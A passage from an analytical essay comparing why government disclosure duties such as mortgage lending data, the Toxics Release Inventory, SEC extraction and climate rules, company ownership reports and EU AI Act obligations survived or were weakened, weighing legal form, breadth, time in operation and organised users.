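Mortgage reporting shows how the people who use disclosed data can gain influence. A 1975 law that passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45 made banks disclose where they lent money. Two years later, Congress required banks to serve the communities where they operated and told regulators to consider a bank's record of doing so when it wanted to merge. Community groups could then use the lending data to oppose mergers. Banks committed $8.8 billion to local lending and services from 1977 to 1991, and more than $1.09 trillion from 1992 to 2000, according to Fung and colleagues. A wave of mergers explains some of the increase, but without the data the groups would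 have had much less to bargain with.

A 1959 law requiring unions to file financial reports was still in force four decades later, but few people were using it for its original purpose. For decades, union members who wanted to see a report had to visit a government reading room or order a copy by post. The Labor Department received only 8,000 requests in 1997, although the law covered 13 million members. GAO estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions were failing to file on time.

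The theory explains slow decay better than sudden reversals. The research behind it mostly covers how legislators and interest groups changed a policy over many years, and gives less attention to officials who stop applying a law soon after it takes effect, as the Treasury did with ownership reports.

### Four explanations compared

Whether these duties survived could depend on their legal form, how many companies they covered, how long they had operated before political power changed hands, or whether organised groups used the information.

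| Duty | Legal form | Companies covered | Time in operation before the main attack | Organised users outside government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Detailed statute | Facilities in listed industries | About 18 years | Strong | Cut back in 2006, restored in 2009 |
| Conflict minerals | Statute and SEC rule | Public companies that need four metals | About 3 years | Some | Hardest part unenforced since 2017 |
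| Extraction payments | Statute and SEC rule | Oil, gas and mining companies | None | Strong | Overturned in 2017, later replaced by a lighter rule |
| Company ownership | Statute with a broad power to exempt | More than 30 million | 15 months, with interruptions | Weak | Ended for American companies |
| Climate risks | Rule under general powers | Public companies | None | Strong | Never took effect; repeal proposed |
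| EU general-purpose models | Statute | Few developers | Under 4 months | Some | In effect |
| EU high-risk systems | Statute | Many, across the economy | None | Some | Postponed |

A disclosure duty's legal form clearly affects whether it survives. The climate rule, which had no statute of its own, is the only duty in the table that never took effect and that an agency could abolish entirely. Congress has not repealed any of the American statutes. The payments duty returned after Congress overturned the rule, because its statute remained in force.

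A statute does not guarantee that a disclosure duty will survive. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over a veto, and the Treasury still exempted almost everyone the Act required to report. The statute behind the Toxics Release Inventory specified who had to report and what, so the EPA had less room to weaken the requirements, and Congress reversed the agency when it tried.

Congress's treatment of PFAS offers a closer comparison. The defence act that made the EPA add PFAS to the TRI every year also required manufacturers and importers to report on the PFAS they had made or used since 2011. The annual additions have continued, but the duty on manufacturers and importers depended on a separate EPA rule. Williams Mullen's *EPA Proposes Broad PFAS Reporting Exemptions Under TSCA, While Shortening Reporting Window* (2026) describes two delays to that rule and a proposal to narrow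 it. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule, Including New Exclusion* reports a further delay in April 2026 and says one proposed exemption would remove most of the companies covered. The comparison is imperfect because the delayed duty is also broader and more expensive to meet. Still, of the two duties, the EPA postponed only the one that left it much to decide.

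A duty's breadth explains less about whether it survived. The broadest duty in the table did badly, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties while keeping those for a few model developers. Duties that cover small companies are especially vulnerable because opponents can present them as a burden on ordinary business owners, as the Treasury did when it ended the ownership reports. But narrow duties can fail too, since a few large companies can lobby as effectively as millions of small ones. Congress overturned the extraction rule even though it covered a single sector, while the TRI survived even as it expanded into new industries.

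Time in operation could explain the outcome in most of the cases. By 2006 factories had been filing TRI reports for 18 years, and newspapers and campaigners had built their work around the data. The climate rule had produced nothing that anyone relied on. But duration is partly a result of survival, since a duty that opponents defeat early will always have a short record. Unions' financial reporting duty also operated for decades without gaining defenders.

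Organised users helped, but only when they had legal or political means of acting. Critics of the TRI cuts lost in 2006, even though an overwhelming majority of comments opposed the cuts, because the EPA did not have to follow the majority. They won in 2009, after control of both Congress and the White House changed. Oxfam, the aid charity, won a court order in 2015 that made the SEC set a timetable for its second payments rule, because the statute required the rule. Large pension funds wanted the climate rule, but no statute required the SEC to keep it.

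The ownership reports had neither kind of protection. FinCEN kept them confidential and shared them mainly with law enforcement, so journalists and campaigners had never used them and had no loss of data to protest. Federal investigators had a use for the reports but worked for the administration that ended them.
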